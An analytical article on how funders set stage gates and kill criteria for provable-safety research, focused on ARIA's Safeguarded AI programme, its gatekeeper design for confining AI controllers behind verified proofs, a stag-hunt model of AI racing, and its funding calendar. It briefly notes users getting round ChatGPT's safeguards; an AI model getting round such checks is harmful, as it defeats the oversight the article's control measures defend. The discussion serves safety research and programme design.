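# Stage gates, kill criteria and interim progress measures in provable-safety research programmes

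## Background: provable safety and the Safeguarded AI programme

Provable safety is an approach to AI safety in which engineers try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within stated limits, rather than relying on testing, as is usual. It uses formal verification, in which engineers describe a program or machine in a precise language and a computer checks a proof that covers every way it could behave. Engineers have done this for small operating-system cores and some industrial controllers. Extending it to powerful AI systems is a far larger undertaking, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into Safeguarded AI, a programme that attempts part of it.

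The argument for proof is that testing can reveal faults but cannot show what a system will do in cases nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safety measures users got round within a day, although its developer had evaluated it for months before release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose in the paper that developers instead supply a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings; a specification, which is a formal statement of what counts as safe; and a verifier, which produces checkable evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification.

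### A small example: keeping a grid at 50 Hz

Great Britain's electricity grid runs at about 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). The *Frequency Risk and Control Policy* (2020) from NESO, the grid's operator, explains that the frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, and that a bigger mismatch moves it further and faster. Dyke's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* gives the statutory limits for steady running as 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. After the sudden loss of a power station the frequency may dip to 49.2 Hz, and at 48.8 Hz customers can start to lose supply.

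A stripped-down world model of this needs one equation:

M · dx/dt = u + w

Here x is the departure from 50 Hz, u is the power that an automatic controller adds or takes away, and w is the unplanned mismatch, which is negative when a power station fails. M is the grid's inertia, and the larger it is, the more slowly the frequency moves. The model also has to assume that w never exceeds some size W in either direction. The specification is that x stays between −0.5 and +0.5 at all times.

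The certificate is the function h(x) = 0.25 − x². It is positive inside the permitted band, zero at the two edges and negative outside, so the frequency can leave the band only if h falls through zero. At the lower edge, the worst disturbance the model allows is w = −W. If the controller always adds more than W there, u + w is positive, x rises, and the frequency moves back into the band. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the upper edge. Checking the controller therefore requires confirming two inequalities, one at each edge. If both hold, the frequency cannot leave the band under any sequence of disturbances within the bound, including sequences that no engineer would have thought to simulate.

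Functions that do this job are called barrier functions, and real grids need more elaborate ones. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) uses a model that links equations for the generators and their controllers to equations for the flow of power through the network. Its specification covers voltage as well as frequency. Before the grid runs, a calculation encloses every state the grid could reach within a set time and checks that none is unsafe. While the grid runs, a separate filter changes the existing controller's commands only as much as needed to keep the system inside the safe region. The paper demonstrates this on two standard test networks, one with 39 junctions. It reports that operators normally choose a handful of emergencies, simulate them and see whether the curves stay within bounds.

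Much of the hope for provable AI safety depends on the fact that a certificate can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed having opaque AI systems search for certificates and checking the results with a program simple enough for people to verify by hand. A wrong proof would then fail the check, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it.

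### The guarantee holds only relative to the model

The argument about h does not show that W is the right number. On 9 August 2019 the grid's operator, then called the ESO, held enough automatic backup power to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, as the security standard required. After a lightning strike the grid lost 1,131 MW of generation. The frequency fell so fast that protective equipment disconnected another 350 MW, bringing the total loss to 1,481 MW. The event affected over one million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026).

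The operator was following a standard that day and had no theorem, but a theorem with W set at 1,000 MW would have been valid and still no help. The model above would also have had the wrong form, because it treats w as an external disturbance, whereas the last 350 MW was lost because the frequency was already falling. Great Britain now has an annual report that defines which frequency risks the network is secured against, which amounts to revising the assumptions every year. The guarantee that Albustami and colleagues give for the more detailed grid model applies only to smooth operation between switching events, so it doesn't cover the moment when a protective relay cuts off a generator.

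Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong and suggest including that uncertainty in the result. If the model has at most a probability ε of failing in each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that comes to about 90%. The proof does not provide ε, however, so it has to be established separately. To the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, they reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but it does not make an accurate model any easier to build.

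Specifications also get harder to write as systems become more general. A frequency band takes one line to specify, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a formal account of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. According to the same paper, formal proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, so the grid is among the easier cases that researchers in the field would like to cover.

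### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

ARIA is an independently run public research funder sponsored by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026), it had 15 programmes by March 2026, had committed over £500m, and has a deliberately high tolerance of failure. A Programme Director designs each programme, chooses and steers its projects, and can redirect a team or close a project. The post normally lasts three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA defends this limit in *Term-limited by design* as a way to force decisions. In *The Creator experience*, it warns funded teams that at least 30–50% of projects may undergo a major change of course, including closure. David "davidad" Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI for almost three years, and then Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as Programme Director.

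The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original central idea was the gatekeeper, an AI-assisted workflow that lets an AI system act only within verified limits. On an electricity grid, for example, the acting system might decide minute by minute which generators to run. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, would help human experts write the world model and the specification. Other AI systems would search for proofs that the acting system met the specification, and a formally verified checker would accept or reject those proofs. If verification of the acting system failed during operation, control would pass to a backup that performed less well but had stronger guarantees.

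Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to address a common doubt about whether the approach could work. Scaffolding (TA1) was meant to address the doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. Its teams would build the modelling language, the proof checker and the software for using them. Machine learning (the original TA2) was to show, in simulation, that an AI controller with proved bounds could outperform controllers without them. Applications (the original TA3) was meant to address the doubt that anyone would adopt such systems, and aimed to end with an organisation using one in daily production. The overall aim was a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds.

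ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in late 2025, after general AI had advanced faster than it expected, and moved the £18m set aside for it into tooling, the new name for scaffolding. In May 2026 a rewritten thesis, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, replaced the original and turned the applications work first towards cybersecurity. The technical areas changed their numbers at the same time:

| Part of the programme | Number in the 2024 thesis | Number since May 2026 |
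|---|---|---|
| Tooling (first called scaffolding) | TA1 | TA1 |
| Machine learning | TA2 | None (cancelled) |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 |

### The terms of the decision

Funders rarely commit all the money for such work at once. They divide the work into phases, each with its own budget and deliverables, and decide after each one whether to fund the next. A stage gate is a planned point at which the funder decides, on stated evidence, whether to continue, change or stop the work. The original thesis included a simple stage gate for the software behind the tooling. Dalrymple intended to pay one or two organisations to work out the requirements, and to make the much larger award for building the software only if that went well.

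A kill criterion is stricter than a stage gate. It is a condition, written in advance with a date, that ends or redirects the work if it is met. For example, a funder of grid research might write that the strand will close if no team has certified a controller for a 39-junction network, including switching events, by June 2027. A gate can still be useful without a kill criterion, but the funder can then be persuaded at the review to continue.

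Since the final goal lies beyond the programme, a gate has to use interim measures, which people can observe during the work and treat as evidence about whether it will reach its goal. One such measure was the simulated controller planned for machine learning, which was to be compared with conventional controllers. Other measures are much looser. For example, Dalrymple proposed to judge the success of the mathematicians working on theory largely by how far they had built on one another's results, and partly by subjective review.

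Down-selection means choosing a few of the teams or application areas funded in one phase to go on to the next. The archived calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describe a first phase for machine learning that paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals, with a single award of £18m to follow. For applications, the plan was to narrow the field less sharply, from a larger number of part-time projects to two to four full teams.

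### Why these decisions are hard here

The programme lasts about three and a half years. The original thesis described it as part of a much longer effort to develop AI with proved guarantees that would help defend society against dangerous AI systems, and called for that effort to take under 15 years. In an illustrative model in the same document, observers in 2024 expect the necessary research to take 30 years, and a successful programme reduces their estimate to 13 years. Reviewers at any gate before the end of 2027 can therefore assess only evidence about a route to the final goal, which would still be a decade or so away.

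A half-finished proof is also much less useful than a half-finished test campaign. Five hundred passed tests are some evidence of safety, though a thousand would be stronger evidence. In the grid example, if a controller has been verified at the lower edge of the band but not the upper, there is no guarantee that the frequency will stay within limits. A team can spend a year missing a single lemma, and outsiders will find it difficult to distinguish that team from one whose approach will never work.

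There are exceptions, which matter for how a programme sets its milestones. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. A verified component can be useful alone if someone needs it. Dalrymple likewise thought that success in any one of Safeguarded AI's three technical areas would make the programme valuable. Yet Ammann adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, so verifying a small component is weak evidence that a large system will be verified.

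Meanwhile, general AI is improving independently of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. If a task needed a specialised team when the funder set the milestone, any general model may be able to do it by the time of the review. The team can then meet its target without adding much, and a strand of work can lose its value while still on schedule. Ammann's response is to keep recalibrating what counts as an ambitious result. That keeps the targets relevant, but it is hard to reconcile with kill criteria, which bind a funder only if it cannot rewrite them whenever the evidence is disappointing.

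## Turning a decade-long goal into claims that can be tested

A kill criterion needs a claim that could be shown to be false while there is still money to save. The final goal of Safeguarded AI cannot be that claim, because the evidence would come too late. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple instead gave each technical area the job of producing a counterexample to a claim that sceptics make about the approach.

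### The sceptics' claims and the demonstrations

Scaffolding, now called tooling, addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the first version of the thesis, gives an example of such a specification. It requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The formula is two lines long, but it depends on a definition of "harmed" and on a world model that can predict what would have happened without the controller. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write those.

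The planned demonstration was a tool that would let experts in fields such as power grids or epidemics build models and specifications without being mathematicians. The models also had to connect, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model would change electricity demand in the grid model. Dalrymple described what success would look like in each area but not what would count as failure, so a reviewer has to infer it. For this tool, failure would mean that grid engineers still needed a mathematician's help at the end of the programme, or that the models could not exchange information. The experts might also complete a specification that omits an accident that later happens. A reviewer could check for such gaps by testing the specification against past accidents. The British power loss of August 2019 would be a fair test of a grid specification if its writers had not built the model around that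 event.

The machine-learning team set out to refute the claim that, even if safety could be specified, training an AI system that provably met the specification would not be economically competitive. Its simulated controller had to beat controllers without certificates on both performance and resilience to adverse events. Failure is easiest to recognise here, since losing on either measure would be enough. The applications teams were to supply the benchmarks so that the machine-learning team would not be judging its own work.

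Even a clear win would have left part of the sceptic's claim unrefuted. The comparison covered how well the controller ran but not what it cost to build, and a grid company might never pay for the modelling it required. The standard of proof also became weaker. The first version called for sound bounds, which are figures that the true risk cannot exceed if the world model is right. In the revised version, Dalrymple also accepted some estimates that are certain to approach the true risk only as computing time grows without limit, provided the method included adversarial training. This let the programme consider more approaches, but a controller with that weaker guarantee would not refute a claim about provable safety.

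Applications was meant to counter the claim that nobody would use such systems, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. The demonstration would have failed if no organisation was using one in daily production by the end of 2027, or if the only user dropped it when ARIA's grant ended. A single deployment would show that somebody will use such a system, but it would be weak evidence about adoption across the economy. Dalrymple also preferred areas where scientists already understood the system, its behaviour was predictable in principle, and lack of trust was holding automation back. Those conditions are sensible for a first attempt, but they select customers with unusually good reasons to pay for proof, so a funder could infer little from success with them about demand for verified office assistants.

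All three claims are that something is impossible or hopeless, so one success can refute any of them. One team's failure does not confirm the claim it tested, because the team may have been unlucky or chosen a poor method. A funder who wants to be able to stop funding the work therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a fair attempt, for example two independent teams working for two years with a stated budget.

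### What "any one success" does to a decision to stop

Dalrymple wrote that the programme would be valuable if any one of its three areas succeeded, and that success in all three would reveal a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI. If each area had a 40% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 78% and the chance of all three about 6%. A funder who needs only one success can lose two areas and still report a valuable programme, but a funder who needs all three should reconsider the whole plan after losing one.

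The lower standard is also hard to fail because it doesn't specify how valuable or to whom, and almost any competent research is valuable to someone. The standard therefore cannot support a kill criterion for the whole programme, although each area could still have its own.

The areas also depended on each other. The machine-learning team's proofs were to go through the checker that scaffolding supplied, and the applications teams were to deploy systems built with both, so an application could hardly have succeeded alone. Scaffolding also appeared to depend on machine learning. Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of HASH, which leads part of the tooling work, wrote in May 2026 that people had originally thought fine-tuning frontier models was a prerequisite for using the mathematical toolkit. If that was right, scaffolding alone would have produced a toolkit that few people could use.

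There is still a good argument for the lower standard. A modelling language that helps engineers run a grid is worth having even if it never contributes to a safe route to superhuman AI, and a funder would be foolish to abandon it because another strand had failed. But the funder would then be paying for an engineering tool, which should compete for money with other engineering tools. ARIA could have prepared for this in 2024 by writing down who would want each area's results on their own and how much ARIA would pay for those results alone. If the larger plan failed, that figure would cap further spending.

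### The strategic model

The larger plan was to change a choice that rival AI developers face. In the thesis, Dalrymple models two players who can each build mainstream AI or commit to a safe design, which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. A player's payoff is 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well and 0.1 for losing to a rival who does so. If there is an accident, both players get 0. The chance of an accident is 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with a safe design. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival has a 5% chance of winning.

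The safe design costs money because, for T years, it earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that the restriction ends. The share of the total value that survives is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ = 1/1.0533 discounts each year's income by 5.33%, the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple wrote. A path of 10 years that earns 16.9% along the way keeps about 66% of the value. ARIA gives the resulting payoffs to a player as follows:

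| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival chooses the safe design, the player should too, since 0.66 is more than 0.51. If the rival chooses mainstream AI, the player does better to choose it as well. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

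Dalrymple estimated that people in 2024 expected the safe path to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of unconstrained AI's value. With those figures α is 23%, and two players who both chose safety would get about 0.23 each, less than the 0.28 they get from racing, so an agreement would be pointless. With a somewhat shorter path the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. The programme was meant to move perceptions to 13 years and 6%, which would make the game a stag hunt. Dalrymple summarised the requirement as under 15 years and over 5%. That is slightly generous, because under the equations the limit is about 14 years when the safe path yields 5%.

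Under the hoped-for perceptions of 13 years and 6%, mutual safety would be only slightly better for each player than betraying a safe rival, at 0.53 against 0.50. If the rival races, choosing the safe design is worth 0.07 and racing is worth 0.28. A player would therefore need to be about 87% sure of the rival's cooperation before choosing the safe design. With the 10-year figures in the table, which Dalrymple presented as the reality after a successful programme, the player would need to be about 57% sure.

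The accident risk matters just as much. Dalrymple set it at 50%, as the least confident value for an unknown risk, rather than estimating it from evidence. If the players thought mainstream AI had less than about a 47% chance of causing an accident, cooperation at 13 years and 6% would no longer be an equilibrium. For someone who cares more about the distant future, a lower risk is enough, about 9% with a discount rate of 1% and the 10-year path. So the programme could have changed perceptions exactly as intended and still left both developers racing, because they were less worried about accidents than the model assumes or did not trust each other.

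### Whether a change in perception can be observed

A funder could have measured the two perceptions directly by asking a fixed panel of government officials and senior staff at AI companies, every year from 2024, how long the safe path would take and what it would earn. Dalrymple offered 30 years and 3% as a picture of current opinion but did not base them on a survey, so there is no baseline for measuring change.

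A panel would have had trouble telling why its estimate had changed. If the estimate fell from 30 years to 20, the reason might be the programme's results or general AI's improvement at proofs. Showing the results to a randomly chosen half of the panel before asking would help to separate the two. Timing would still be a problem, because the most persuasive result, a system in daily production, was due at the very end. Dalrymple's own figures also have the perceived path still three years longer than the real one after a successful programme. A gate that depended on perceptions could therefore close work that was succeeding.

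Ammann's 2026 thesis defines success in the narrow sense as credible demonstrations and a working toolkit within the programme's lifetime. Ammann treats a change in what researchers, engineers and standards bodies believe achievable as a further effect, and expects it to build slowly. ARIA is also introducing interim measures across the agency. Its chief product officer, Pippy James, said they cover new research communities, emerging capabilities and flows of capital (Grove, 2026, *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*). None of these would show whether rival developers had become more willing to cooperate. Evidence about perceptions could strengthen a case for continuing, but before the end of 2027 it is too slow and too hard to attribute for a funder to use it as grounds for stopping work.

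### Premises without a test

The sceptics' claims are about what the research might fail to do. The plan also relied on developments outside the programme, which no team's milestones covered, so a team could meet every target and still find that its work had lost its purpose.

One premise was that developers might not openly release dangerous dual-use AI, which is as useful for attack as for legitimate work. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment because success would make accidents rarer but misuse easier, and wrote that its outputs "must not proliferate irreversibly". If somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model, secrecy achieves little. Restraint by the two players in the strategic model also achieves little in that case, because anyone who can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can run it outside a gatekeeper.

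The plan also depended on international agreement being attainable. Racing remains an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so better technology alone does not stop rivals from racing. The revised thesis proposed joint workshops, working groups and information-sharing with other countries, but set no date by which any government should have shown interest in restricting its developers.

The remaining premise was that the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed would not arrive by default. ARIA requires every programme to pursue something unlikely to happen without it, so this premise was in effect a condition of funding. But the thesis included no planned check on whether the premise still held. By 2026 all three premises had weakened or failed, and the programme changed course.

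A funder can treat such premises much like technical claims by writing down what would show they had failed. The entries below are examples of what ARIA might have written in mid-2024.

| Claim | Premise | Observable sign of failure | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can confine dangerous AI to verified systems | Nobody openly releases AI that is equally dangerous | Independent testers find that a model with public weights gives serious help with cyberattacks | Every six months from January 2025 | Put defences against attackers with unrestricted AI first |
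| Rivals will agree to take the safe path | Governments can reach an agreement in time | No two governments with leading developers have opened formal talks | End of 2025 | Fund only work that is useful without an agreement |
| A dedicated machine-learning team is worth £18m | General AI will not gain the needed abilities by default | An unmodified general model completes a sample of the team's planned tasks | One month before the award | Cancel the award and move the money |

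Much of this evidence is public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, over a hundred companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have publicly backed open-weight AI. On agreement, the legal-affairs publication Lawfare describes a shift towards AI optimism among liberal democracies in international forums, under pressure from the Trump administration, industry and geopolitical competition. These signs of a trend do not settle either premise. A lack of common standards, for instance, does not mean that anyone has released a dangerous model. The table therefore names particular events, so that a reviewer can check whether they have happened.

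### Testing the most doubtful part first

Once the claims are written down, a funder has to choose which to test first. Steven Chu, a physicist who set up the US energy research agency ARPA-E while energy secretary, told Grove that a project might need A, B, C and D all to work, with one or two of them crucial. ARPA-E wanted teams to work on the crucial ones. Chu said that researchers left alone tend to do what is sure to succeed, because it earns them a good progress report and keeps their funding going.

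Astro Teller, who runs X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology, makes the same point with a joke. In *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016), the project is to have a monkey recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. A team worried about its boss's next visit will carve a fine pedestal, but the pedestal is worthless if the monkey never talks. *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* (Teller, 2016) explains that X therefore asks teams to name their biggest risks and bases its milestones on them. A team that removes a major risk can receive more budget or grow slightly. For Loon, which was developing balloons to provide internet access, an early milestone was a balloon that could stay up for three months.

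Teller's main example is Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The team could make the fuel easily enough, and the main doubt was whether it could ever compete with petrol on price. The team closed the project when it could see no way to do that within five to ten years. The argument for the rule rests mostly on simple arithmetic. Teller and Chu are describing organisations they led, and neither compares projects that began with the hard part with similar ones that did not.

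Suppose a project needs two parts to work. Testing the hard part costs £20m and has a 30% chance of success, while testing the easy part costs £10m and has a 95% chance. Starting with the easy part costs £29m on average, because 95% of the time the team then spends another £20m on the hard part. Starting with the hard part costs £23m on average, because 70% of the time it fails and the team never has to test the easy one. A third part with an 80% chance of success should go before both if testing it costs only £1m. The average cost is lowest when the team divides the cost of each test by its chance of failure and starts with the lowest result.

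The arithmetic holds only if the team can test the parts in any order. X's advice depends on the same condition, since the tasks it suggests postponing are relatively simple ones that a team knows it can do later. A monkey can learn Shakespeare without a pedestal, but nobody can prove that a controller is safe without a world model and a specification. In Safeguarded AI, it was doubtful whether a verified controller could compete, and testing this required a modelling language and checker that the programme had yet to build. A funder who demanded an answer immediately might have stopped work on a sound idea because the tools were poor.

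Teams can sometimes work around this by using a rough version of the missing part. In the thesis, Dalrymple raised the open question of whether each area could start sooner with a preliminary version of whatever it depended on. For example, a grid team could write a model of one small network by hand, use existing barrier functions for the proof, and measure how much the guarantee reduces performance. A good result would justify building better tools, though a bad one would be harder to interpret. Still, if the verified controller performed much worse than an unverified one even on a small network that experts had modelled carefully, better software would be unlikely to close the gap.

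International agreement also depended on the demonstrations, which were supposed to help bring it about. Even so, ARIA could have asked officials and developers in 2024 whether they would accept the safe path if it took 13 years and yielded 6% of unconstrained AI's value. People may answer such a question too hopefully, so a yes would have proved little, but several firm refusals would have been strong evidence against the strategic plan. Asking would have cost ARIA almost nothing.

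## Ordering the technical areas, phases and milestones

The parts of Safeguarded AI depended on one another's results, so the order in which ARIA funded them affected how soon anyone could find out whether they worked together. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple planned six rounds of funding. The first was for theory, in which mathematicians would design the language for world models, specifications and proofs. The second was for a small applications phase, and the third was for machine learning. The last three were for the rest of tooling: the backend, or the software that stores models and checks proofs; the interfaces through which engineers would use it; and sociotechnical work, in which social scientists would develop ways for different groups to agree on acceptable risks.

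Theory had to start early because every other part of the programme would use its language. Dalrymple expected to fund researchers for one or two projects each and to let them switch problems every quarter or even every month. ARIA lists 22 theory projects and wanted them to produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages. With so many projects, one failed idea was unlikely to stop the work. But somebody had to merge the results, which could all be good mathematics and still not combine into a usable language.

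### Why applications moved from last to second

Dalrymple put applications last in the first version of the thesis, but moved them to second place after feedback that the tools might not suit real problems. Putting them last makes sense if the application teams are there to use finished tools. Moving them earlier let the teams state their requirements while the mathematicians and programmers could still act on them. Suppose the theory teams had settled on a language for quantities that change smoothly, and a grid company then explained that it also had to model the sudden action of protective relays. The mathematicians could have accommodated this in 2024 by changing a draft, but by 2027 the programmers would have had to rewrite finished software.

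ARIA opened the applications call in August 2024, offering £5.4m to about ten teams for pilots of 12 to 15 months, ending by March 2026. It wanted both product developers and the organisations that might use their products. The teams were to write models and specifications by hand, or find existing ones, and arrange them as a "curriculum" of test problems from simple to complex. They also had to collect data, design ways to evaluate a controller, and find a credible route to deployment. ARIA committed to tailoring the programme's AI systems to these problems.

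The early start had limits. Teams without tools could explain what they needed but could not test whether the tools provided it. ARIA planned to fund only two to four teams in Phase 2, to work full time on a proof of concept and then a deployable product, so most of the requirements would come from areas it later dropped. (The call gives the Phase 2 budget as £8.4m in one place and £8.2m in another.) Phase 1 teams could also apply for Phase 2 funding, which gave them a reason to present their own problem as a good fit. Still, £5.4m was a modest price for learning what customers wanted before ARIA paid for most of the software.

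ARIA did not follow the rest of the plan in order. The theory call came out in April 2024 and the applications call four months later. Sociotechnical work, the backend and the interfaces came next, and machine learning opened last, in April 2025. ARIA had been looking for candidates since August 2024, when it requested expressions of interest from people who might run the machine-learning organisation (ARIA, 2024). Difficulty finding one may explain the delay. Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether the UK had, or could attract, strong enough participants for machine learning.

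### Small awards before large ones

In several strands ARIA planned to spend a small sum on information before it committed a larger one. The terms varied a good deal:

| Strand | First commitment | What ARIA would learn | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | £5.4m for about 10 teams, 12–15 months | Which areas had suitable problems, data and customers | £8.2m–£8.4m for 2–4 teams |
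| Machine learning | £1m for up to 5 teams, 3.5 months | Whether any team had a credible plan | £18m for one organisation |
| Backend and interfaces | The first 12 months of awards totalling £14.2m, for 3–6 teams | Whether the teams understood what they had to build | The remaining 15 or 18 months of the same awards |
| Sociotechnical work | £3.4m for 2–6 teams, up to 18 months | How groups might set acceptable risks and govern the technology | £1m to evaluate social effects |

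ARIA (2024) planned a second phase smaller than the first only for sociotechnical work. The first phase cost about two-thirds as much as the second in applications, but less than 6% as much in machine learning. This difference is reasonable because the application teams were producing test problems that the whole programme could use, even if ARIA took none of their areas further. A rejected proposal for running a machine-learning organisation is of little use to anyone, although ARIA kept the right to share applicants' general ideas about governance with their competitors.

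By the backend and interface call in February 2025, ARIA had merged the two awards Dalrymple had planned for the backend, one for requirements and one for building the software. It would award funding for the full term, 27 months for the backend and 30 for the interfaces, with a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. By then, backend teams had to show that they could draw up comprehensive requirements for turning the theory into software, and interface teams had to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. ARIA would then continue, redirect or close each project, depending on the results.

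A single long award avoids a second competition, which for machine learning was to take about six months from call to decision. It also makes hiring easier, and ARIA expected some teams to recruit early in the project. But ARIA would have to end an award to stop the work, whereas under the original plan it could have stopped it by not making a second award.

### The terms of the machine-learning award

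The Phase 1 call, dated 2 April 2025, offered each team enough funding for the equivalent of one or two full-time people. ARIA said the purpose of this phase was to let more teams prepare a thorough proposal and to reduce the risk of the large award. Teams that missed the 30 April deadline could send a shorter proposal until 17 August. ARIA would not pay these teams, but it would invite the successful ones to discuss their plans with the programme team, including its Scientific Director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

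ARIA has been vague about how many machine-learning teams it funded. In June 2025 it put the number at "a handful", and its archive of past calls gives it as "up to 5". It named the 22 theory projects and six sociotechnical teams, but its lists of funded projects do not include the machine-learning teams.

Phase 2 was to be a single award of £18m covering 2026 and 2027. Anyone could apply, with or without Phase 1 funding, but the host had to be a UK-based non-profit. A company or university could take part by creating an affiliated non-profit with its own board. These requirements reflected concern about misuse, which also shaped the application form. Applicants had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones, which covered the board, security, recruitment and long-term finance.

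Applicants also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6m, a fifth of ARIA's own contribution, payable if ARIA made the award. These promises gave ARIA only a weak second opinion on the applicants, because a funder who pays only if ARIA picks the team can leave the hard judgement to ARIA. The requirement probably did more to help the funded organisation survive. ARIA wanted it to become financially independent and keep working after the programme ended.

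The most important stage-gate term was ARIA's warning that it "may choose to fund zero teams" if it had confidence in none of them. Funders often feel obliged to spend a budget they have announced, and the warning removed some of that pressure. But it was not a kill criterion, because ARIA published the qualities it would assess, such as the team's technical ability and the strength of its organisational plan, without setting a minimum for any of them.

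Phase 1 could also tell ARIA only a limited amount. Its deliverable was, in effect, the Phase 2 application. One or two people working for three and a half months provide at most seven person-months of work, and most of the page allowance was for organisational matters. Applicants had to propose metrics and measure what existing tools could do, but ARIA did not ask for a prototype. The phase could therefore help ARIA to distinguish well-prepared teams from poorly prepared ones, but it would provide very little evidence on the claim that the £18m was meant to test, the sceptics' view that an AI system with proved bounds could not compete.

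ARIA expected to receive the full proposals by 1 October 2025, interview the shortlisted teams in November and give its final decision in December.

### The calendar

ARIA included the main delivery dates in the April 2025 call so that applicants could plan around the other strands, and it repeated them in June. The table below adds the planned start of machine learning and the 12-month review of the backend and interfaces, due around June 2026 if those teams began on time.

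| Date | Milestone | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | The machine-learning organisation begins work | An applicant good enough for the £18m award |
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation signs off the initial requirements for the backend and interfaces | Requirements documents based on the theory so far |
| About June 2026 | ARIA decides whether the backend and interface teams continue | The requirements and the first interface designs |
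| July 2026 | ARIA cuts applications to two to four areas | Results from the first applications phase |
| September 2026 | Theory teams hand over the full specification of the languages | Agreement among the theory projects |
| August or September 2027 | Backend and interface teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance | The languages, and an organisation able to maintain the code |
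| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots | Working software, AI systems and a willing customer |

Some of these dates fall in an awkward order. ARIA would review the backend teams about three months before they received the finished languages they had to implement. It could judge the quality of a team's requirements, but these would be based on drafts of the languages. A team might pass in June and discover in September that checking a proof in the final language took far too long on a real computer. ARIA would also choose the application areas more than a year before the software was complete. By July 2026 it would know a lot about each area's data and customers, but much less about how well the tools could handle its problems.

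The applications strand also had a funding gap. In 2024 ARIA planned to decide on Phase 2 in early 2026, around when the first projects ended. The new calendar moved the choice of areas to July, about four months after the last date for Phase 1 work. Unless ARIA extended their funding, successful teams might have lost people while they waited. They would then have had 17 months to produce something a customer could use. ARIA later dropped the Phase 2 call, so the problem never arose in this form.

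The schedule left little room for delay at the end of the programme, because the application teams would receive the completed software three or four months before their pilots were due. If the theory had arrived three months late and the programming had still taken as long as planned, the software would have been ready in November or December 2027, as the programme was ending. ARIA intended the application teams to use early prototypes, which would have reduced this risk. But an organisation that runs a grid or a hospital is unlikely to put a prototype into daily use, so the last few months mattered more than they would in an ordinary research project.

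### Why so much depended on one team

Nearly every other strand depended on the machine-learning organisation. Backend teams needed its requirements for the connection through which AI systems in training would submit claims for checking. Interface teams were designing ways for engineers to work with AI assistants that the organisation had yet to build. Application teams had nothing to deploy without its systems. The organisation was also due to approve the initial requirements and, at the end, maintain the code.

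The machine-learning strand was a single point of failure, meaning that its loss could stop everything that relied on it. ARIA planned to fund several teams in each of the other strands, so that one could fail without ending the strand. For machine learning, it planned to fund one organisation, which might not exist when applications opened, and it reserved the right to fund none. The calendar included no substitute. If ARIA had rejected every applicant in December 2025, it would have had about five months to find someone else to approve the requirements.

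Even a successful applicant would have struggled with the timing. In its first five months, a new non-profit would have had to recruit researchers, set up a secure laboratory and learn enough about two other teams' software to approve the plans for it. It would then have taken over the finished code with only three or four months of ARIA's funding left. From 2028, maintenance of the programme's main product would have depended on other money the organisation had raised.

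The sociotechnical teams had a related problem. Part of their job was to examine how the machine-learning organisation decided what to release, but their projects were due to start in March 2025 and last up to 18 months. They would have worked for about nine months before the organisation existed and finished when it was about nine months old, before it made many of its important release decisions.

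Giving the research itself to one organisation made sense because fewer people would have access to dangerous methods and the research goals were hard to separate. ARIA wanted AI systems that could help to write world models, reason consistently about them, verify that a plan was safe, and train controllers. It warned applicants not to tackle these goals in isolation or one after another.

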